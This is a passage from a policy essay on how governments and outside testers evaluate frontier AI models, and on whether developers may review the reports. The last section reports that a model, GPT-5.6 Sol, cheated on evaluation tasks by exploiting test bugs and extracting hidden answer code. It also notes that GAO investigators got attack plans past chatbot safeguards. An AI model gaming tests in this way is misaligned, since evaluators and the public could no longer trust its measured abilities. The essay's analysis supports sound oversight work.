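He wrote that none of these cuts affected the conclusions. Government reports could also include a list like this, which takes little work to produce and lets readers see what kind of evidence is missing.

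OpenAI has also voluntarily disclosed more about the confidentiality and publication terms it sets for outside testers, so commercial sensitivity is a weak reason for keeping the equivalent terms for government testing secret.

METR supports the arrangement as a way to try out third-party testing without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. That is reasonable for a nonprofit that works by invitation, but the same clause would be harder to defend in a government agreement, because the public expects its government to provide oversight.

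### The halt to CAISI's reports

American officials can stop a report from being published, regardless of what the developer wants. On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources, and describes a dispute inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees.

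On June 26, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. He supported the NSA's role in testing but argued that public findings help the researchers and companies that evaluate models. He credited CAISI with exposing security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models so that American businesses could avoid them, and asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

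CAISI did publish again, at least on Chinese models. It released an assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17 and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI on July 23. In December, NIST's list of AI news included new CAISI guidance on measuring uplift and handling incidents, but no later assessment of a particular model. The list is incomplete, so this is only weak evidence that there were none.

CAISI still published some results for American models as comparisons. The appendix to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, includes scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. CAISI had tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off.

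It is hard to judge how much information the pause kept from the public. The two CAISI evaluations that Budd cited were of Chinese models, so the center may have been publishing little about American models before June.

The administration does not control every government tester. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), for example, works for Congress. In November, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop GAO investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks. GAO named all four products, while CAISI's reports on American models were still not public.

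### How location affects what a developer can check

A developer can correct only the errors it can see, and that depends largely on where the model ran.

| Test | What the developer can compare with the report | What it may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Its own record of prompts and answers, unless it agreed not to keep one | Scoring rules and parts of the agent environment |
| On-site evaluation | Records on its own machines and any notes it cleared | The evaluators' private analysis |
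| Secure enclave | The code it approved and a signed record of what ran | Questions and answers |
| Weight transfer | Whatever the government shows it | Nearly everything else |
| Classified test | Perhaps a summary | Questions, transcripts and possibly the score |

Suppose UK AISI reports that a model completed a simulated attack in four of ten attempts. If the developer served the model and kept logs, its engineers can review all ten. They might find that the company's servers failed during two of the unsuccessful attempts and the agent stopped. The fairer score would then be four out of eight, or 50% instead of 40%.

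A developer that promises not to log prompts loses this check, though the government can partly restore it. Officials keep the transcripts anyway, so after the test they could show the developer the disputed ones and then stop using the questions in them.

After a weight transfer, the developer still has its own copy of the model but does not know how officials ran theirs. A government can check its own installation, as CAISI did in its GLM-5.2 assessment. CAISI ran the model on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends, and chose the compressed version that Z.ai seems to provide to users. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to rule out errors in the set-up.

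Developers have the least chance to correct findings from classified tests. Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Budd reads this as letting the NSA's director decide when sharing is appropriate, but the sentence that gives the director a decision may refer only to which models count as covered. On either reading, the order does not entitle a developer to see an assessment or respond to it. A developer that asks whether its model is covered would presumably at least be told yes or no.

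Even a developer whose staff had security clearances might struggle to dispute a classified result, such as a weapons scientist's judgment that an answer is harmful. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment particularly helpful in classified areas because developers may lack the necessary data or expertise. A developer also cannot fix a problem if it receives only a score, so officials have to turn the finding into something its engineers are allowed to read, as the NNSA did with its list of warning signs for nuclear conversations.

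### The right to reply in the European Union

The EU has published rules on when a developer may answer the Commission's findings, but they cover only cases in which the Commission is considering a fine. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings.
2. The developer can then ask to see the file. It receives every document that the findings mention, with other parties' secrets blacked out.
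3. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read most of the remaining file without redactions, but may not pass on what they learn.
4. The developer has at least 21 days from the findings to reply in writing, and can ask for more time.
5. The Commission decides whether to impose a fine or close the case.

The reply can be up to 50 pages long, with at most 4,700 characters a page, which allows nearly 40,000 words. Annexes of evidence do not count towards the page limit. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

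The outside experts work much like a clean team. The developer must give the Commission their names in advance, and they cannot be the developer's employees when the Commission sets the terms of disclosure. Experts who take a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or the three years after it must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents.

The Commission also decides what counts as confidential, though a developer can argue for redactions. It can require anyone who supplied a document to justify each confidentiality claim, and may treat the information as not confidential if they don't. If it rejects a claim, the information's owner has one week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure, to take place at least a week later.

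The right of access does not cover the internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel. This could matter if a fine depended on a secret test. The Commission might treat test questions written by its staff as internal. The developer would then have to answer findings based on material that even its outside experts had not read. But the Commission can disclose what it needs to prove a violation, and a court might be reluctant to uphold a fine based on evidence the developer could not examine.

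The regulation does not give the developer a right to see a draft of an ordinary evaluation or 21 days to answer it. The Commission can test a model before opening proceedings. A developer might rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives people a right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure that would harm them. The 21-day period would suit pre-release testing badly because it would use up most of a 30-day window.

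### Arguments for and against review

The best argument for review is that testers make mistakes and that small choices in the set-up can change a score. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics benchmarks without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. The same tester can also get different results for the same model. CAISI reported an ExploitBench score of 21.4% (±0.9) for GLM-5.2, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports 24% for GLM-5.2 and does not explain the difference.

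Developers know a lot about how to get good performance from their models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design valid tests, and OpenAI gave METR a set-up guide for its Codex software before the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. Such advice is safer when given before a test, because the developer does not yet know which results it would want to dispute.

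Review also encourages developers to share confidential information. METR thinks it is valuable for companies to be able to give outsiders technical details they won't pass on, and very reasonable for companies to check a report for accidental leaks. Briefly delaying publication can also protect the public if a report describes an attack that still works.

The main argument against review is that developers have little reason to correct errors in their favour. Suppose a draft contains ten errors, each changing a model's danger score by one point. Five make the model look more dangerous and five make it look less dangerous, so they cancel out. If the developer reports only the first five, the final score will be five points too low, even though every correction was accurate. In the earlier example, a developer worried about its safety record might not mention the two server failures, because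 correcting them would raise the model's hacking score. A second government team could reduce this bias by checking the draft for errors in both directions.

Evaluators who know that the developer must approve their report may also soften it before the developer sees it. A list of redactions would not show those changes.

These arguments support letting developers correct facts, propose redactions and comment on conclusions, but not letting them approve publication. A developer can protect its secrets and point out mistakes without being able to suppress a report.

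When the Government Accountability Office audits a federal agency, it normally gives the agency a fixed period of up to 30 days to comment on a draft, then prints the agency's comments with its own response. This long-standing procedure would also suit AI testing, though the tester could give the developer just a few working days to comment.

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report already sets out one disagreement this way. It quotes Z.ai's claim that the model's coding ability is roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Directly below, in a "CAISI Comment", CAISI responds that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software-engineering test. Readers can see what each side measured, and Z.ai did not have to agree to the wording.

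### A dispute over whether cheating counts

Figures from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol can be used to work through an example of a dispute. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% chance of success, rather than UK AISI's 80%. In some runs, the model exploited bugs in the test or broke the task's rules. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these runs.

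| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose a government tester had collected the same data over an API and drafted a report with a headline figure of more than 270 hours. The developer objects that the test overstated the model's ability, and finds the run in its logs where the model extracted the answer. Officials confirm this in their own transcript and agree that the model did not solve that task in the intended way, so the developer has so far corrected a factual error.

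The developer then asks officials to report 11.3 hours. This is a dispute about the conclusion, because counting every cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability. Without the bugs, it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the runs out avoids that assumption but removes all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the range is so wide. Officials interested in hacking might also want to know how well the model finds bugs in a test.

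The best solution is to fix the bugs, clarify the rules and repeat the affected tasks. Officials with query access can repeat the tasks only if the developer keeps the account open, whereas a government with its own copy of the weights could start at once. If there is no time, officials should publish all three estimates and say which scoring rule they chose before the test.

METR published all three measurements and explained that its standard method counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of them robust. It still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI provided. A government could also cite such scores, but should make clear that they came from the company whose model was in dispute.

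If the developer had a veto, it could block every version except one that reported only 11.3 hours, less than a twentieth of the figure in the draft.

If the tasks were classified and officials had run the model themselves, the developer might see only the 270-hour figure. The developer could suspect that the model had cheated, since METR had detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. But the developer couldn't show this without a transcript, so officials would have to find the cheating themselves.
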